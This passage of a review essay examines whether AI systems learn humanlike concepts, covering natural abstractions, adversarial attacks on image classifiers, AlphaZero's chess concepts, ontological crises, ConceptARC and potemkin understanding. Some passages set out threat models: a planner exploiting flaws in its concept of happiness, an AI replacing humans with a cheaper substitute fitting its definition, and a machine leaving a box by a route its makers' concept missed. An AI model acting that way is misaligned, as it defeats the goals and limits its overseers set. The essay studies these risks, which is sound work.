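Wentworth replied that the systems do need to share an environment but don't need similar senses or goals. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but both became useful concepts for us as our capabilities grew. He accepted that it would count strongly against the hypothesis if systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge, provided that the goals called for general-purpose capabilities and the systems had acquired them. In his view, narrow or weak systems might use only some of the natural abstractions, but a very capable one would use nearly all of them, because the alternatives, such as simulating everything at the quantum level, would take an enormous amount of computation.

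This is a reasonable answer to the game with the grid, which is too simple to require general capability. Another reader pointed out that if both systems played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. But the first answer makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because whenever a system lacks a concept, a defender can say that it isn't capable enough yet. A fair test would therefore have to measure capability without looking at the system's concepts.

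A system that can learn a concept also won't necessarily do so. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. Humans worked out what the dance means, which suggests that minds very unlike a bee's can learn the concept. But it took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees, and most people never need to know it. Similarly, a machine with no interest in people might be able to work out what promises are but never need to.

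Experiments on convergence have had mixed results. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, separately trained image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But early work also found features that appeared in one network and not in another, and separate training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks learning a small algebraic task developed different representations in different orders, even when the architecture and data order were the same. The evidence from animals is also mixed. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, but only some species arrange these neurons in the pinwheel pattern found in the visual cortex.

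Differences like these don't refute the hypothesis, since two systems can have the same concept and implement it differently. Agreement between networks doesn't prove it either, and it doesn't prove the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that modern networks are converging on common internal representations. Networks might agree only because they have similar designs and training data.

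### Convergence that can fail

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, offers a more modest explanation of the agreement, modeled on evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move quickly and efficiently through water. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea but look nothing like them. The shark's shape depends on having a backbone, so a similar environment produces it only in animals that already have one. On this account, concepts are convergent abstractions. Different learners reach them because they face similar data and pressures, and may lose them when these change.

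The strongest of these pressures is the need to compress information. An exact physical description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough to describe it as a single object. Since storage and computation use resources in every physical system, the essay's author expects basic concepts like "body in space" to be very widespread. Aliens who had never met us should also have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and cause and effect. Other concepts depend on more shared circumstances. Aliens who lived at roughly our scale should have concepts of liquids, containers and tools, but the author expects them to share our concepts of money, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

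In a comment on the essay, one reader doubted that this is really a different view. If the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use few resources, they apply to every mind, and both hypotheses lead us to expect the same concepts. The hypotheses lead to different expectations only where agreement depends on something more specific, such as the design of the learner. The essay's main evidence that agreement sometimes depends on such specifics comes from image classifiers.

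An ordinary image classifier labels most photographs as people would, but an attacker can make it confidently classify an apple as a toaster by changing the pixels so slightly that people barely notice. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggest that the classifier has learned a rule close but not identical to ours, and that the attacker searches for images where the two differ. They suspected that the difference comes partly from how people see. A person sees an object from many distances and with constantly moving eyes, while a classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture. So they trained a network on four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with added noise, jitter and small changes in contrast and colour. They also combined the outputs of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes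 the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still responding to a dog.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the network got about 72% of pictures right under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The network matched or beat the best defences, although they had not trained it on attacked images. The changes needed to fool it also began to make sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, an attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. The LessWrong essay takes this to show that networks reach humanlike concepts of mountains and elephants from internet images, but only if their design makes them classify consistently across scales.

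Most of this robustness disappeared under a tougher test, published well before the essay. An attacker normally calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the network's randomness and its method of combining predictions made that calculation unreliable, which hid its weaknesses from the standard attacks. They replaced the combining step with a simple average, calculated their attacks over many random versions of the input, and then used the resulting images against the original network. Accuracy fell from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. (They measured the 62% under the standard attacks, using the released code.) Fort found a bug in the first version of their report that had allowed changes ten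 times too large. These figures come from the corrected version, which tested 100 images and did not cover models with extra training on attacked images.

The changes also look more humanlike, which is a separate finding. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the altered images make sense to people, though others do not. They also point out that robust networks tend to have interpretable weaknesses, but such weaknesses don't guarantee robustness, as an earlier defence called ME-Net had already shown. The classifiers thus support the essay's warning that agreement on ordinary cases can hide a different concept, but they give much less support to its suggestion that what is missing is seeing at several scales.

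A defender of natural abstractions can fairly say that the hypothesis is about general-purpose systems, not classifiers of tiny still pictures. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that the weakness also affects large modern models such as CLIP, which links images to text. According to the essay, the same divergence appears without a hostile attacker, when someone simply searches for the image that a classifier rates as most like an apple. A powerful planner told to produce as much happiness as possible would run this kind of search over the whole world. Even if its concept of happiness differed from ours only in cases that nobody had ever met, the search could lead it straight to those cases. The essay's author has the same worry about an AI's concept of goodness.

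## The view that a superintelligence would think in other concepts

Red light has the longest wavelengths people can see and violet light the shortest, so physicists put them at opposite ends of the spectrum. But the two look alike to the eye, and painters put them side by side in a colour circle, which comes from the way human vision works. Many other human concepts also depend on what we are like. "Table" and "pebble" suit creatures of about our size. We group things under short headings partly because we can keep only a few of them in mind at once. We call a plant a weed when it grows where somebody doesn't want it. A mind with other senses, a far larger memory and other purposes might have little use for these groupings.

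*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's), gives three reasons an AGI might develop concepts unlike ours. There may be many accurate ways to divide up the world, and which one a mind uses would then depend on its needs and design. Concepts that nobody has thought of may work better than ours on hard problems. And the world may be very different from our picture of it, in which case a mind that models it better will move away from our concepts. If either of the last two points is right, greater capability could make a machine's concepts less like ours.

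The essay predicts alien concepts mainly in physics and mathematics, and in activities that a machine invents for itself. Since the ancient Greeks, we have replaced our concepts of fundamental physics but not our concept of a dog, and there may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by the features people already use. Nobody needs the concept of a pawn until they play chess, and a machine might take up many activities that are unfamiliar to us.

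### How alien?

Yudkowsky put the view most strongly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. According to item 33, an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Nobody could read the matrices of numbers inside it, and he thought that even if someone could, their contents very probably wouldn't translate into comprehensible human thinking. Item 33 gives little argument for this, but item 32 gives part of one. Text leaves out most of the thinking that produced it, so a system trained on text might learn to predict the words in a quite different way.

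Wentworth believes that his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes mainly from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which in his view Yudkowsky basically rejects. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth works out what would follow if no one could faithfully translate human concepts into a powerful AI's own. Developers could not give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions as people meant them, because nothing inside it would correspond to what people meant. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, it would apply its own concept of "humans", and it might replace us with something that met that definition but took fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations with human concepts, which would break down in new situations. Wentworth writes that a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He puts the chance that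 Yudkowsky is basically right about the concepts at perhaps 10–20%.

He admits that it is an oversimplification to say the translation would fail completely. The more realistic worry is that human concepts can be translated into the machine's own terms, but only at great length. Developers would then have to instil that translation very precisely, and a small error could leave the machine with a different goal.

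Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement with human concepts when they concern actions, and least when they are what he calls reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand". A machine that never experiences effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, and have no general notion of easiness. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, being willing to let people correct you) heavily reflective.

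Other readers questioned this. One asked whether two people, whose brains also differ, would then misunderstand each other in the same way. If the difference is only one of degree, someone has to show that the gap between people and machines is large enough to cause serious trouble. Another pointed out that people's behavior also depends on what goes on inside them, so a machine that predicts people efficiently should represent their values fairly explicitly. The reader compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. A machine that often deals with people has plenty of use for a concept of what is easy for them, even if it may have no use for a concept of what is easy for itself.

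Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that training on human data makes humanlike concepts more salient to an AI and makes the AI more likely to care about them, "but this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkeys are astronomically more likely to succeed, but they will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a tangle of internal forces determines what an AI steers towards, and that knowing the word "kindness" won't make it pursue kindness as we mean it. Their argument is about what an AI would care about, and it concedes much of what item 33 denied about what an AI would understand.

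### Evidence from chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so it can be used to test whether a very capable learner forms human concepts without human data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero (2021)* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the activity inside the trained network, although nothing in the training had rewarded the network for resembling people. Many of these concepts became predictable during training at around the same time as the network's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

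*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for what AlphaZero might know that people don't. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network positions from its own games and from human games. At one late layer, activity varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. They took this as only a rough hint that AlphaZero's games contained some additional concepts.

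To find them, they treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, so in each position it prefers one line of play over others it has considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of a rejected one. Schut and colleagues searched for the simplest direction along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

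minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries in v, so minimising it removes entries that aren't needed to represent the concept. A direction that meets the condition may represent the reason for the plan. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on chess's Elo scale, so its expected score against the weaker was about 61%. The concepts should therefore be ones that emerged late in training.

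They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that version then chose the right moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They tested the remaining concepts for novelty by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each one, and eliminated 27.1% of those.

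Finally, four grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried four new puzzles per concept. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. The sample is small. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and 24 of 52 new ones after, and the smallest gain was a single puzzle. All four players saw AlphaZero's lines, so the study can't separate the effect of those lines from that of practice, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

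The puzzles give a better idea of how alien the concepts were. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to that square. The advanced pawn left a weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. Provoking pawns is an old idea, but following it with a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four. In another case, a player seems to have learned nothing. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed one afterwards, when AlphaZero chose to gain space while behind in material.

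Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and human players differ mainly over which concepts they consider relevant to a position. People learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that AlphaZero doesn't have. This difference is much milder than the one item 33 describes, but the method was likely to find mild differences because it kept only concepts that another network could learn and that appeared as simple directions. The results show that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not how many they would be unable to learn. Shared concepts are also more likely in chess than elsewhere, because people designed the game and the program is given the same board, pieces and aim as they are, whereas outside chess a machine has to work out for itself how to divide a situation into parts.

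### Goals stated in someone else's concepts

Differences in concepts matter most when a machine must pursue a goal people have stated in their own terms. People care about things in their world models, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care how these things really are. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy isn't satisfied if the stranger's smile turns out to be a grimace. To pursue such a goal, a machine must find out what in the world, if anything, the person's concept refers to. Wentworth analyses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*.

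An AI can match people's judgments without sharing the concepts behind them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

An AI would do better to aim at the thing people care about, but that thing may exist only in their model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Similarly, a family might ask an AI to keep its ancestors happy. The family believes the ancestors' spirits are still around and wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are. The AI's world model contains no spirits, so "happy ancestors" refers to nothing in it, and the AI would predict the world badly if it adopted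 the family's model instead. It may understand the request as well as any anthropologist and still not know what would count as fulfilling it.

Even an alien with a very different world model could find the pattern that the word "tree" refers to. The hardest concepts to find are those that don't correspond to anything so regular.

A similar problem can arise within a single mind as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that replaces the model of the world its goal refers to. Suppose the machine starts out with the family's beliefs, and somebody writes its goal in terms of spirits. Later it drops the spirits because they don't help it predict anything. Its goal is then undefined, and it can't rank its plans until it finds a substitute, a situation de Blanc called an ontological crisis. The paper's own example is an agent that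 must keep part of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined.

He proposed translating the goal. Suppose a function U gives a value to every state in the old model, O₀. The agent looks for a function φ that matches each state in the new model, O₁, to the old states it most resembles. It then values a new state s by calculating U(φ(s)). The agent chooses φ, along with a second function in the other direction, so that each model simulates as closely as possible what the other predicts the agent will observe and what its actions will do.

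De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's first model of the corridor had four places, and its new model had five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the old ends to the new ends and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. But this was an easy case, because the agent could detect when it had reached an end under either model. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

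Choosing the closest match in the new model would give odd results for the ancestors. The family believes that offerings make spirits happy, so the closest match might be any state with food on the altar. The machine would then keep putting food there even though there are no spirits to receive it. Some families who had lost their belief might want that. Others might abandon the duties, keep them as a way to honour the dead, or revise only those that fear of the spirits had distorted. What the machine should do depends on the family, so a better theory of what is on the altar won't settle it.

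Losing a belief in spirits is also a mild case, since the rest of the world stays as it was. Wei Dai says the same of losing faith in God in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. His harder case is a robot that collects spare change around the house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and its program crashes because its goal requires a list of coins and the new model supplies particles. Dai thinks people avoid this because they keep their everyday model and consult physics when they need to, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain. He doubts that this will still work if minds can one day merge or make countless copies of themselves, because it may then be unclear what counts as one person.

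### Holding two sets of concepts

One reply to this view is that a superintelligence could reason about the world in its own concepts and still use ours to understand people, much as people keep old concepts alongside new ones. A historian of medicine can tell you which patients a doctor in 1600 would have called melancholic and why, without believing that they had too much black bile. A superintelligence would have an advantage over the historian because it could question living people. If it began as a language model, it would also have learned from human writing from the start, so it wouldn't have to reconstruct our concepts from outside.

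On this account, a machine asked to make people happy should work out what our concept of happiness is, refine it in ways we would endorse, and use the result. This works even if happiness, like tables, doesn't appear in fundamental physics. One reader made a similar point in response to Dai's essay, saying that learning apples are made of atoms hadn't made it any harder to eat them.

The reply shows that a mind with alien concepts could also have ours, but not that it would use ours when it plans. A historian can write about melancholy without treating anyone for it, but a machine that serves people has to act. If it only checks its plans against our concepts, a powerful search may find plans that exploit any flaw in its version of them, just as a search can find images that fool a classifier. Even a perfect version may give no answer in cases that people have never considered. For example,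 the historian could defend several answers to whether the doctor in 1600 would have called a patient melancholic if the patient's mood depended on a brain implant. More research might not help, because nobody in 1600 had any reason to settle the question.

### Choices that human concepts don't cover

We can picture a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as height, weight and brightness. Learning can add a dimension. Until the age of about five, children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, so "more juice" means both to them. Once they can tell the two apart, their old concept of "more" doesn't determine whether a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one.

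Adults faced a similar question when aeroplanes arrived. Landowners knew where their land ended on the ground, but how far up their rights extended had hardly mattered before, and it was unclear whether they could forbid an aeroplane to cross. Courts and legislatures eventually decided that ownership stopped at a certain height. A machine that knew exactly what earlier landowners had in mind could not have derived that answer, since most of them had never thought about aircraft. A machine told to stay inside a box would be in the same position if it found a way of leaving that its makers' concept of "inside" didn't cover.

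In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would often have options that no human could have dreamed of. He can't give direct examples of these, so he uses an analogy. He imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and he tells their story in seven short memoirs.

The humans in the first memoir build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when the ants begin to die. In another memoir they may act freely but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. Conitzer then restricts what the humans may do. Humans who may only give the ants information can't explain an infectious fungus to them. Humans who may only act in ways that ants would recognise can lead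 infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. If the humans must treat the anthill as sacred but may change anything else, they spread through the galaxy to defend anthills.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to decide what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Better knowledge of ants might not help the council, because ants have no view about relativity. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, since ants that could understand the choice would have to be different from actual ants. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what was good for them.

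The analogy holds only if a superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that people, with help from language, culture and AI, could always learn enough to contribute to the decision. But he sees no reason to be confident about this, and he suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what we can comprehend. Still, people can learn unfamiliar concepts, whereas nobody can explain a fungus to an ant. Grandmasters apparently learned something from AlphaZero's lines after a dozen or so examples, and societies that had never thought about airspace made rules for it once they had to.

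Whether our concepts fail us would therefore depend largely on how much a superintelligence could explain. If it can describe an option well enough for us to judge, it can ask us what we want, even when our existing concepts don't cover the case. Otherwise, even a perfect grasp of those concepts may not tell it what we would want. Asking also takes people's time, so a machine that made millions of unfamiliar decisions could ask us about only a few, and it would have to judge for itself which ones we would care about.

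## The view that performance can outrun understanding

An AI that had to judge for itself which unfamiliar choices people would care about would need a good grasp of human concepts, and its developers would normally test whether it had one. But some researchers think an AI can do very well on such tests without the understanding that the same score would show in a person. If they are right, a more capable AI would not necessarily have a better concept of happiness or consent, and its developers might not find this out until it faced a case unlike any in the test.

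### What the sceptics would accept as understanding

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention usually concerns something outside language. On their account, a system understands an expression if it can work out the speaker's intention. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained on text alone cannot learn how they relate to what speakers intend.

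Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this view with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts replying in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk well enough. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks, so it can't give any useful advice.

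This has failed as a forecast about language models, since a present-day model would give sensible advice about the bear. The octopus learned from only two people's messages, while a language model learns from a vast amount of writing about bears, sticks and weapons, which preserves much information about how these things behave. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice has meaning only for the person who reads it. But then understanding in their sense might not affect what a system does, and we could find out whether an AI sorts new cases as people do without settling whether it understands. Their argument also covers only systems trained on form alone. Many leading models also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running programs, though a model trained mainly on text may still miss much of what people know through their senses.

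Melanie Mitchell applies a different standard, by which a system grasps a concept if it can apply it to new instances that look quite different from the old ones. In Quanta Magazine she describes an image classifier that scored well without grasping any of the concepts. A researcher was suspicious of its results, and it turned out to be ignoring the images and going by how long each file took to open, since images of different classes were stored in databases with different access times. Mitchell also thinks machines must meet her standard for ordinary concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones.

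Her view of superintelligence is surprisingly close to Pinker's. She criticises discussions that imagine a machine surpassing people at every cognitive task but still lacking common sense. She writes that human intelligence is bound up with goals, values and culture, and that a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. So she could accept that such a machine would understand us and still deny that a high test score shows we have built one.

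### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers can test Mitchell's standard with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced groups of simpler puzzles, with each group built around one concept, such as "inside and outside". A solver that has the concept should do well across the whole group. People did much better on these puzzles than the machines of the time. Mitchell concluded in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI systems.

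By 2025 the best model had closed the gap in scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They presented each grid either as an image or, as is usual in tests of AI, as a table of numbers standing for colours. They also asked for the rule in words and judged by hand whether it was the intended rule, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The models in these results could also run Python programs.

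| | Correct grids from numbers | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule found from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw only images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule.

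In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude stated correctly. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were an arbitrary code, and Gemini got the new grid wrong. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude found the least common colours and chose the one with the second-lowest colour number, which happened to be the right answer.

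The comparison with people is less secure than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues did not test whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts. They also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those rules hid a shortcut, people would have used one about a quarter of the time, much like o3. That is unlikely, but the 7% figure is probably too low. The models' rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only slightly more than half of the comparable cases, so it would be too simple to say that a model has or lacks the concept of "top and bottom".

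With images, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they struggled to read the grid's size from the picture. Scores can therefore understate a model's understanding as well as overstate it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, repeated the test of consistency on newer models. They used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, which no model could have memorised, each with ten test grids. The reasoning models they tested were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it entirely, these two figures would be about the same. If it had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would complete only about 1% of the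 puzzles. The models fall between these extremes. Some of their errors may be slips in filling in a grid, which a person who understood the rule could also make.

Mondorf and colleagues then looked at the models' internal representations. Puzzles clustered mainly by what the solver had to do to the objects, such as move, remove or recolour them, and less by concepts like "inside and outside". This shows that the models had formed general abstractions, though mostly not the ones the puzzles were meant to test. The clustering is weaker evidence that the models think differently from people. A puzzle about moving the objects inside a box involves both movement and containment, and a person asked to group such puzzles might also group them by movement.

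### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Marina Mancoridis and three colleagues, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when a test designed for people is a fair test of a machine. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all of their haikus wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore be enough to test a person. For any interpretation f that a person might have:

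if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A machine might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still interpret the concept wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were said to be nothing but façades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed 40% of the time at writing or editing an example. The paper gives the classification failure rate as 55% because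 it uses a scale on which guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

The researchers call this combination of answers irreconcilable with anything a human would give. A reply on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it. The researchers measured no human baseline. They only gave examples of mistakes that, in their judgment, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The reply's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models, even after halving all the published rates. (That makes the models look better than they were, because only the classification rate needed halving.)

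The objection refutes the claim that only machines fail in this way. If people also misapply concepts they can define, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in people either. But this gives us no reason to trust a machine's definitions. A correct definition of consent would be poor evidence that a student or a machine could recognise consent in a hospital. We therefore need to compare how often each of them fails. The best comparison here is from ConceptARC, where people gave unintended or wrong rules less often than the models did, but did sometimes give them.

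Some of the tasks also test skill along with understanding, since people can know what a sonnet is and be unable to write one. Classification tests understanding of the concept more directly. However, the examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about some of them.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked it to classify what it had written. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, did so less than 2% of the time. When the models instead wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini's grading was wrong in about 33% of cases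 and GPT-4o's in about 23%. The researchers count every such error as a misunderstanding of the concept, though a calculation mistake could produce the same error.

### Agreement inside the networks

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, separately trained models come to represent the world in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether this similarity means that the models have understood the same things. They gave 16 language models, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion adjustable weights, 800 questions divided equally between school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. They did not compare the models with people.

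The researchers measured similarity with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of a matrix X hold one model's internal activity on one question, and let Y hold another model's activity on the same questions. After subtracting the averages, the score is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models arrange the questions in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

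Pairs of models were more alike on questions that most models got wrong (an average similarity score of 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). In mathematics, they were more alike on easy questions (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. They also divided each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average score was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, which means the models processed the questions in similar ways but produced their answers differently. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score may reflect little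 more than a shared design.

This is good evidence against inferring shared understanding from similar representations, and it weakens one argument for natural abstractions. But it is not evidence that the models failed to understand the questions, since two doctors can both understand a disease and reach the same correct diagnosis by different reasoning.

Usama and Chang also found that a classifier trained on one model's activity could predict with 66% accuracy whether another model would be right, slightly better than the 62.9% it would get by always guessing the more common result. Removing the activity it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. They conclude that the models have information about correctness in common but hardly use it. However, a signal can predict success without producing it, just as a student's confidence can predict an exam result even if the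 student would probably get much the same mark without it.

### What a request leaves out

People leave many requirements out of their requests because any listener would infer them. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question asking whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get his car cleaned. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the assistants Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes this error to what it calls salience bias. The question states the distance but not the need to bring the car, so the models work out the best way to travel 50 metres.

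The experiments in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) show more exactly what goes wrong. The researchers measured how strongly each of seven models favoured one answer:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. A longer distance should make driving to the coffee shop more attractive, but it shouldn't matter for the car wash, because the car has to be there in any case. In all seven models, though, the preference for walking fell with distance along the same S-shaped curve for both trips. Mentioning the car wash only lowered the curve, by at least 2.0, which divides the odds of "walk" by about seven or more. The need to bring the car thus affected the models' answers, but only as one consideration among others, when it should have settled the question. Six of the seven favoured walking to the car wash in every wording, and across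 three such scenarios they got only 9 of 108 prompts right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18. The researchers scored the models' immediate answers, with no reasoning beforehand.

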